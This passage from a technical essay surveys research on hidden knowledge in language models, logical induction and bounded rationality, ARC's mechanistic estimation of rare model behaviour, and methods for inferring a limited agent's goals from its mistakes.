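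A model has full knowledge of a fact, relative to a scoring method, if K = 1. External scoring methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one.

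The experiment used three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. If the listed correct answer was not among the samples, they added it. They trained the probe on a separate set of about 2,000 questions.

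The probe gave a higher average K than any external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and had given the listed answer a probability below 1%.

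One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked whether each answer was correct, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, but it ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. This made K 1, because full knowledge in this sense depends only on the order of the answers.

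The result resembles the puzzle about 1591, because the probe uses activations that the model computes after someone has supplied the answer. The probe therefore measures recognition, and a system can, unsurprisingly, recognise more than it can produce. But the "True" score also measures recognition, and the probe did better than that too. The comparison is weaker because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the external methods had no training. The definition also requires the internal method to beat every external one, and only three were compared. A model fine-tuned to judge answers might close some of the gap.

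Choosing whichever of the 1,000 samples the probe scored highest raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

### Follow-up work in 2026

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden knowledge through behaviour alone, without repeating the probe experiment, so it could test 13 models, including some whose activations are not public. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in the context of the original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model can answer four questions about it, two wordings in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

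GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33% of them. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may depend on context, so the right prompt would bring it out. If so, the gap Gekhman and colleagues measured depends partly on which external methods they tried.

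*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions that had at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this number for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it, although most of the questions needed no logical steps.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, accuracy fell when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens. Most of the benefit of real reasoning came from recalling related facts on the way to the answer. The model's stored facts were the same in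 every condition, so whether it "knew" an answer depended on its inference budget, the amount of reasoning it could do before answering.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Classical Chinese texts. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, but it used phrases of doubt less often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. Chen and colleagues call the perplexity internal knowledge, but under the definitions in *Inside-Out* it would be external, because it comes from the model's output probabilities.

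### What a successful probe shows

A probe can succeed because the network has already computed the answer or because the probe has learned to compute it. A flexible enough probe could compute the exclusive-or from the two raw bits, so its success wouldn't show that the network had done so. The same rule applies as in cryptography, where an extractor must be too weak to find the secret on its own. Researchers can check for this problem by training the same kind of probe on a meaningless control task, such as learning a random label for each word. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is only weak evidence that the network computed the answer.

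This is an argument for simple probes, but some researchers prefer complex ones. A network's later layers are not linear, so a linear probe on an early layer may miss information that the network itself can use.

A linear probe is unlikely to supply a factual answer itself. If its training examples did not include a particular book, it cannot have learned that book's author from them. It could still learn what plausible answers look like in general, but that is a less convincing explanation for the 9% of questions on which it ranked the correct answer first, because the wrong candidates were the model's own guesses and many would have been plausible too.

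A different control tests whether a model's activations reveal anything that another model's would not. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or those of other models reading it. Over all questions, the other models' activations were usually about as good. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 80% agreement on factual ones, so a probe trained on another model's activations can do well by detecting whether that other model will succeed.

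Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage. A likely reason is that any capable reader can tell how hard a mathematical problem is, while only the model's own activations show whether it has stored a particular fact. However, this control tests for private information rather than knowledge, since a model can know who wrote a book even if another model also encodes it.

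Even when a probe reads a signal that belongs to the network, it may not be measuring what researchers intended. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes experiments that corrupted a model's activations layer by layer, for true answers and for false answers that came from strong associations. The model produced both through nearly the same internal process. This suggests that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something from memory, not whether what it recalls is true. A probe trained to detect truth, including one meant to detect lies, might therefore classify a confidently remembered mistake as true. The BMW answer looks like a mistake of this kind, and the probe did rank the right answer higher there, but that is only one example. Gekhman and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem than most because it compares answers to the same question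 instead of judging unrelated statements.

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information a probe reads. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations that carry the information and checking whether the output changes. But a definition of knowledge shouldn't require the network to use the information in answering the question, since that would rule out hidden knowledge by definition, just as Flint's go-kart test rules out the map on the sinking ship. The right requirement depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could reveal dangerous facts after a better prompt or more reasoning should look for information that a simple probe can recover, whether or not the model now uses it. To show that a model is withholding an answer, the evaluator also needs evidence that the information affected its output.

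## What should a limited reasoner believe about what it has not worked out?

A system that has not worked out an answer may still have good reason to think one answer more likely than another. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed amount, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture, but probability theory gave them no way to work out by how much. *Logical Induction* proposes a standard for how strongly a reasoner should believe such statements before it can prove them.

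### Why probability theory leaves no room for doubt

Suppose we know what program a computer is running but not what it will output. We may be uncertain because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case we could settle the doubt by looking at the coin. Or we may know the input but need to think for longer to work out the result, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd.

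Probability theory works well for the coin but doesn't allow any doubt about the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues give the following argument:

1. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
2. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2".
3. The probability that the digit is a 7 is therefore at least as high as the probability that 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1.

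If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives "it is not a 7" a probability of 1. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would naturally answer one in ten, which breaks the rules in either case. I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Later theorists suggested applying the rule in step 1 only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B, but that does not determine what the probability should be before the proof.

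The usual defence of the rules of probability is an argument about betting. Suppose a reasoner with a credence of 0.7 in a statement will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true. If its credences break the rules, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can also do this just by knowing more arithmetic than the reasoner. A model that has ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors of 1591, and so has a credence of 0.59 that 1591 is prime, will pay 59 cents for a ticket that is worthless in every possible world. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) concludes that avoiding every Dutch book would require logical omniscience. Its remedy is to protect the reasoner only against bookmakers whose strategies an efficient algorithm can produce.

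### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market that opens every day. The definition has four parts:

- **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language. A price of 0.75 means that it will buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true.
- **Proofs.** A separate process slowly proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have produced every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
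- **Traders.** A trader is a strategy that decides how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs to prepare its strategy for day n is at most some fixed power of n.
- **Exploitation.** A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems proved so far do not rule out.

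A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues require the reasoner to write down its prices to separate what it already believes from what it could infer with more computation. For example, most people already know that 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count the ones in a long sum to know whether it is even.

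Suppose a reasoner's price for "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, the trader cannot lose and gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is provable by itself, and shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents. Buying ten of each costs $5 in total. Once the process has proved "A or B", these twenty shares are together worth at least $10, because at least one of the sentences must be true.

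### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. On day n, it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all the efficient ones.
2. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a set budget, and repeats this for every budget of a whole number of dollars. It then adds all the orders together, with less weight for traders further down the list and for larger budgets. The result is one large combined trader.
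3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. Suppose that at price p one trader buys 0.9 − p shares of a sentence (selling if this is negative) and another buys 0.5 − p. Together they buy 1.4 − 2p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.7. If the combined trader would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at about $1, where a buyer has almost nothing to gain. When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all of them at once.

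The combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on over all days, which never exceeds $1. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, its part of the combined gains would grow without limit, and the budgets would keep the other traders' losses from cancelling it out. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Continuity also removes the paradox raised by the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not, no price would be stable. Traders whose orders change continuously with the price cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, and a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents.

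### A far digit of π

Suppose that on each day n, a reasoner must assign a probability to the sentence that the nth digit in a chosen series of digits of π is a 7. Each digit's position is so remote that nobody can compute the digit by that day. Suppose also that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no efficient trader can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than that.

If the reasoner's price keeps returning to 15 cents, a trader can sell a share each time. It receives 15 cents and pays out $1 one time in ten, so it gains 5 cents per share on average. If the price keeps returning to 5 cents, a trader can gain the same amount by buying. Either trader must limit its open bets, because an unsettled bet counts as a possible loss, but it can bet again once proofs settle the earlier ones. Either would eventually exploit the market, so the prices must approach 10 cents. The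 price for any particular digit later moves to 0 or $1, when the reasoner has had time to learn the digit.

The result depends on the digits being hard to predict. If there were an efficient way to predict them, some trader would use it and the prices would come to reflect it. This happens with prime numbers, because a trader can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime. If a logical inductor is given a new number each day and must price the claim that it is prime, it may at first rely on how common primes are, but its prices will approach the correct answers. No efficient factoring method is known, so the inductor may have to keep relying on frequencies for questions about the factors of large numbers.

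### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues show that the criterion alone implies many properties that earlier writers had wanted from a limited reasoner. One is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The limiting prices obey the rules of probability, and the price of every provable sentence approaches $1, so a logical inductor is logically omniscient only in the limit.

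More surprisingly, a logical inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, and the proofs lengthen much too fast for the proving process to keep up. The probability that the inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received results from Srinivasa Ramanujan without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones he could not yet check. Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the probabilities assigned to the three outputs come to add up to 1 long before the inductor could run the program.

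Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in that about 80% of the sentences they price at about 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion converges as the number of sentences grows. But it may not converge. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit of π determines whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a block of a billion true sentences the reasoner will look badly calibrated. Evaluators who test an AI system's calibration on closely related questions may run into the same problem, because one wrong guess can affect hundreds of answers.

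The theorems on self-trust concern a reasoner's beliefs about its own future beliefs. A logical inductor may now think a sentence unlikely, but if it supposes that it will later give the sentence a probability above 95%, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95%. It therefore treats its later beliefs as better informed than its present ones. There is a sensible exception for paradoxical sentences about its own future probabilities.

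### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime", because it works through every efficient strategy and finds its prices by brute force. They also acknowledge that it has no way to choose which questions to work on next. Someone who wanted its estimate of whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, could not direct it towards related questions.

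No one can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to reach a good answer. Suppose a computable formula gave, for any sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. One could then find out whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever at or below one of these levels after the given day. No computer can settle that question for every sentence of arithmetic, so no such formula exists.

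The most serious limit for an evaluator is that the criterion does not constrain beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor with all its prices set to 0 on day 23 would still be a logical inductor, because traders could profit from the mistake only once. It could also be wrongly certain that 1591 is prime on the day someone asks. The theory excludes only errors that an efficient strategy could keep exploiting forever, so evaluators cannot use it to predict what a given system believes today.

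Evaluators could choose a weaker or stronger class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the method would work as well with traders limited to linear time (a number of steps proportional to n), which would make the reasoner faster but less able to detect patterns. The choice of traders changes which patterns the reasoner must learn, but the guarantees still apply only in the long run.

### From beliefs to choices

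*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. In one example, an agent can take a guaranteed payment of 0.6 or a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. Standard decision theory recommends computing the digit and taking the larger payment, which is useless advice if the digit is the 10¹⁰⁰th. If the agent cannot predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

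According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent cannot simply use a logical inductor's prices as credences and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Unless the agent sometimes chooses at random, this requires beliefs about what would happen if it chose differently. Another of their examples shows how difficult such beliefs can be. An agent can take a certain 0.5, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 0.5 and pays nothing otherwise. An agent that knows everything, including what it will choose, cannot choose the best option here. If it is going to take the 0.5, the other option is worth 1, which is better. If it is going to take the other option, that option is worth nothing, and the 0.5 is better.

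Their theory instead considers an agent that faces a long series of decisions and sees only the rewards of the options it takes. Each time, the agent makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
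- **Testing.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly has to choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a new remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises 0.6. Following it always yields the promised 0.6, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it, and from some point on the agent's estimates must be at least 0.6. By the first condition, its average reward must also be at least 0.6. The digits yield only 0.5 on average, so the agent has to take the certain reward in nearly every round. If the certain reward were 0.4, the agent would learn to choose the digit, because a hypothesis that recommended the digit and promised 0.49 would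 yield more than it promised on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a balance, which limits how much reward it can promise. The hypothesis that promises the most determines the agent's choice, pays the promised amount from its balance and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small regular allowance lets them eventually bid again. In the example where one option depends on the agent's own program, the agent learns to take the certain 0.5 almost every time.

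The theory shares the main weakness of logical induction, since its guarantees hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on any given problem. They also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent can meet the theory's standard only if it has more computing power than the hypotheses it has to consider.

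The testing condition also matters for anyone inferring what an agent wants. A boundedly rational inductive agent will occasionally choose the digit over the certain 0.6, because it has to test hypotheses that predict a higher reward. An observer who saw only one of those rounds might wrongly conclude that the agent likes to gamble.

### Estimating a computation without running it

Logical induction offers guarantees about an endless series of questions, but a safety evaluator usually needs an estimate for one particular system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, without having to see it happen. Sampling is poorly suited to estimating rare behavior. If a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million, a test with 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing this behavior.

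*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member's overview of the work, describes the aim as "mechanistic" estimation. The term has no exact definition, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The overview gives the example of estimating the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, as 1591 does, and −1 if it has an odd number.

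Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 even and 470 odd, for a total score of 60. Sampling assumes that the other numbers follow the same pattern, so it estimates the average score as 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated. The 1,000 known scores are then no evidence about the rest, and the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. If the presumption is right, the small surplus of even numbers was just luck and the mechanistic estimate is much better. Mathematicians proved long ago that the scores average zero in the limit. According to ARC, their being unrelated would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed.

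Similar reasoning applies to neural networks. Suppose a single unit outputs its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without trying any inputs. For a whole network, the researchers calculate statistics such as the mean and variance for one layer and use them to calculate those of the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this takes much less computation than sampling for wide networks of a simple type. ARC conjectures that for every network architecture, some mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling when averaged over random weights.

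The networks in that demonstration were untrained. Training adds structure that random weights lack, so it may be badly wrong to presume that a trained network's parts are unrelated. ARC hopes to detect this structure as it forms and use it to correct the estimates, but admits in its overview that it does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Looking for the structure only after training may not work. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs, and a finished network could in principle be scrambled in this way.

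ARC's approach produces a mechanistic estimate, a definite number that someone can calculate today, but its accuracy depends on its presumptions. A logical inductor will eventually correct any bad presumption that an efficient trader can exploit, but nobody knows how long the correction will take.

### Credences tied to time and effort

A definition of belief can borrow the practice of attaching a date to every credence. An evaluator can then ask what probability a model assigns to 1591 being prime after a given amount of work. A model that divides by one prime after another might assign 0.59 after four divisions and 0 after twelve. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty assumes that the agent makes ideal use of its world model. If the definition instead used the credence the agent had reached when it answered, "prime" would be an honest answer after four divisions but not after twelve.

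This is harder to apply to a language model than to a logical inductor, which outputs explicit probabilities. A language model can state one probability that a number is prime, assign a different probability to outputting the word "prime", and have activations from which a probe predicts a third. An evaluator has to decide which of these is the model's credence before checking whether the model's answer matched it.

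Logical induction also suggests a way to judge whether credences are reasonable without comparing them to an omniscient reasoner's. The evaluator can check whether betting strategies with a stated amount of computation would make money from them. For example, 46 numbers between 1500 and 1700 are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and 27 of them are prime. Suppose a model gives each of the 46 a probability of 27/46 of being prime, and strategies can trade shares at that price which pay $1 if the number is prime. A strategy that can only divide by those four primes cannot tell the numbers apart, so it buys one share in each, paying $27 and getting $27 back. A strategy with time for thirteen divisions per number can test every prime up to 41, which is enough to identify all the primes in this range. It gains about $22 by buying a share in each of the 27 primes and selling one in each of the other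 19 numbers. The model's credences are therefore reasonable if strategies are limited to four divisions per number, but not if they are allowed thirteen.

An evaluator using such a test has to choose the strategies before looking at the answers, because a strategy that stored the answers would beat any model that was less than certain of them. The result also applies only to the 46 credences as a group, so it cannot show that 0.59 was an unreasonable credence for 1591.

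## How can a limited agent's goals be told from its mistakes?

An agent may choose the worse of two options because it prefers that option, or because it has not worked out that the other is better, as with the model that calls 1591 prime after four divisions. To tell which, an observer needs an account of how an agent with a given goal behaves when it cannot work everything out.

### Choosing with limited computation

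The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real buyers and sellers have limited time and ability to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes his main alternative to perfect rationality, satisficing, in which an agent deliberates only until it finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 just before a buyer who would have paid £350,000 calls, but this doesn't show that the seller prefers less money.

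I. J. Good proposed that agents should maximise expected utility after accounting for losses from deliberation. Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* splits the value of a computation into the benefit of better information to a decision and the loss from computing, for instance through delay. A diagnostic program might find a slightly better treatment if it ran for another ten minutes, but in intensive care the delay could do more harm than the better treatment would prevent. A rough answer can therefore have a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

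An agent that tries to follow this advice exactly has a new problem, because it must work out which computations are worth doing. A chess player with one minute per move would have to know which lines of play to examine, and choosing the best set of lines can be harder than choosing a move. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by looking for the best program instead of the best deliberation for each decision. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility that program l can be expected to achieve when it runs on machine M in a range of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

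l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

A perfectly rational agent responds in the best conceivable way to everything it observes, even if no program could compute that response in time. No program for an ordinary computer can play chess this way under tournament rules, because it would run out of time if it searched every line to the end. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results, even if nobody knows which.

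Bounded optimality can make an agent less accurate without changing its goal. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it can use a procedure that takes five seconds and earns an average reward of 0.5, or one that takes seven seconds and earns 0.7. The slower procedure is better if the deadline is eight seconds, but only the faster one finishes if the deadline is six. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within ten seconds, the faster procedure meets it 50% of the time and earns 0.25 on average, while the slower one meets it 30% of the time and earns 0.21.

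This theory derives behaviour from a goal. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's statement of the problem, and the program need not represent that function. An observer who wants to know a system's goals must instead infer the utility function from the system's behaviour.

### Paying for computation or running out of it

Theorists model an agent's limits either by penalizing computation or by restricting the machine the agent runs on. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) review both approaches in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. In their example of a penalty, an agent is asked whether a number is prime. A correct answer adds 10 to its utility, passing adds 1, and taking more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million) subtracts 10. If the agent expects the calculation to take longer than that, it will pass, because a slow correct answer would add nothing overall.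 An observer who overlooked the penalty might conclude that the agent prefers 1 to 10.

The effort of following evidence can also explain behaviour that looks like prejudice. Suppose two people are offered the same evidence about whether a defendant is guilty, and each stops listening once they are confident enough. The early evidence points to innocence and the later evidence points more strongly to guilt. Someone who already leaned towards innocence may become confident early and stop, while someone who leaned towards guilt keeps listening and becomes convinced of it. They reach opposite conclusions although both want to be right.

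Halpern and colleagues restrict the machine by using finite automata, whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in. They designed a family of automata for a world that occasionally changes, such as a stock market. As the number of states grows, the automata's results approach the best possible, provided that changes are rare enough. The automata also reproduce choices that people made in a series of experiments.

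The two models predict different behavior when the reward is higher. If a correct answer earned 100 instead of 10, an agent that loses reward for computing would do the slow calculation and keep 90, while an agent that can't run for more than 2²⁰ steps would still pass. An observer could therefore raise the reward to find out whether an agent is saving effort or has reached its limit, but this works only if the agent wants the reward.

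### A maze with two prizes

Suppose an agent in a maze can collect one of two prizes. Prize A is worth 8 and is six steps away, and prize B is worth 5 and is two steps away. The agent takes B. An observer who assumes the agent is ideally rational would conclude that it prefers B, since it could have had either. But an agent that plans only three steps ahead would not have found A, so it may have taken B even though it prefers A.

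The observer can tell these explanations apart by moving the agent to a place where A is three steps away and B is still two. An agent that prefers B will take B again, but a three-step planner that prefers A will now take A.

An impatient agent with perfect foresight could make the same choices as a short-sighted planner, so taking A in the second test doesn't prove that the agent plans only a few steps ahead. Suppose each step of delay reduces a prize's value to the agent by 20%. When A is six steps away, it is worth 8 × 0.8⁶, or about 2.1, and B at two steps is worth 5 × 0.8², or 3.2, so the agent takes B. When A is three steps away, it is worth about 4.1, so the agent takes A. A better test is to leave A six steps away and show the agent the route. The short-sighted planner should then go to A, but the impatient agent will still take B.

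An ideal reasoner would already know the route, just as it would know the factors of any number it was given, but telling a limited agent the route saves it the search. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a secret in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. By the standard calculation, learning the first 20 digits is worthless, but it reduces the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million.

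### Mistakes as random noise

The most common model of imperfect choice is the Boltzmann model, which treats mistakes as noise. The probability that an agent takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β × R(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × R(s, a′)) over every available action a′

where R is the reward and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very high β it nearly always takes the best action.

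In the maze, this model predicts that an agent that values A at 8 and B at 5 will take B with probability 1/(1 + e^(3β)), which is 50% for β = 0, 18% for β = 0.5 and 5% for β = 1. A three-step planner with the same values takes B every time. An observer who uses the model and sees the planner take B ten times out of ten will wrongly conclude that it prefers B, because under the model an agent that prefers A has at most about a one in a thousand chance of doing this.

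The Boltzmann model accounts for how much an action is worth but not for how hard that is to discover. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate this flaw with an agent that goes to its preferred star in one maze but settles for a different star in another maze, where the preferred one is harder to find. The best route is equally long in both mazes, so the model cannot explain the difference.

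### Inferring the goal and the limit together

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models the agent's search. It assumes that the agent examines a limited number of possible states, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The limit varies randomly between rounds of planning. The paper's program keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each observed step, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step, and it extends a plan only when the agent has finished it or departed from it.

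This lets an observer infer a goal from a plan that fails. In one task, an agent needs keys to reach one of three gems. It uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. The agent can no longer get the blue gem, but the program still correctly infers that this was its goal.

The table compares the program with a Boltzmann baseline on four tasks. It gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of the agent's actions.

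| Task | Possible goals | Limited-search model | Boltzmann baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% |

The baseline's scores for the gems and the servers are no better than chance, but much of the gap comes from the observer's limits, not the agent's. The baseline has to work out good behaviour for every possible goal in advance, which took too much computation for the larger tasks. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues revealed the observed paths to it beforehand, it scored 80%, 96% and 100% on the last three tasks.

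A small comparison with people gives stronger evidence for modelling the search. Eight people judged what an agent wanted in ten examples from the gem task, including six in which it took a poor route or failed. The limited-search model's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the baseline, even though the baseline had extra help. This shows that the model reasons about goals much as people do, but not that its estimates are correct.

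Jacob and colleagues estimate each agent's goals and how much computation it uses. They call this amount a latent inference budget because the observer never sees it directly. Testing every possible budget separately would be slow, so they use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A single long run shows what the agent would have done with each shorter budget.

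They tried the method on three tasks:

- **Mazes.** Simulated agents planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model.
- **Describing colours.** People had to describe one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. A budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will interpret a word. The method was about as accurate as the Boltzmann model (84.0% against 83.9% when players were grouped by skill), but it also indicated that the weakest players described colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes thought about their partner.
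- **Chess.** The method predicted 44.2% of human moves, against 43.8% for the best existing approach. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move.

The chess result supports the claim that budgets measure something real, since players with more time presumably do think further ahead. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win. Only the maze experiment tested whether the method could infer unknown rewards and budgets together, and its simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed. Even so, the method inferred budgets more reliably than rewards, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards.

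Later papers cover more kinds of goals and limits. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops the fixed list of possible goals and proposes new ones as the agent acts. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses a few demonstrations to infer what a person wants a robot to do, and represents that goal as a short computer program. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with limited memory, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models of agents that must use resources to get information about their situation.

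The same person may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fit a single reward function to everyone's behaviour but let the planning depth vary from moment to moment. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method predicted people's actions with 64.7% accuracy for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, so in these tasks allowing for limited foresight improved the predictions without much changing the conclusion about what people wanted.

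### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

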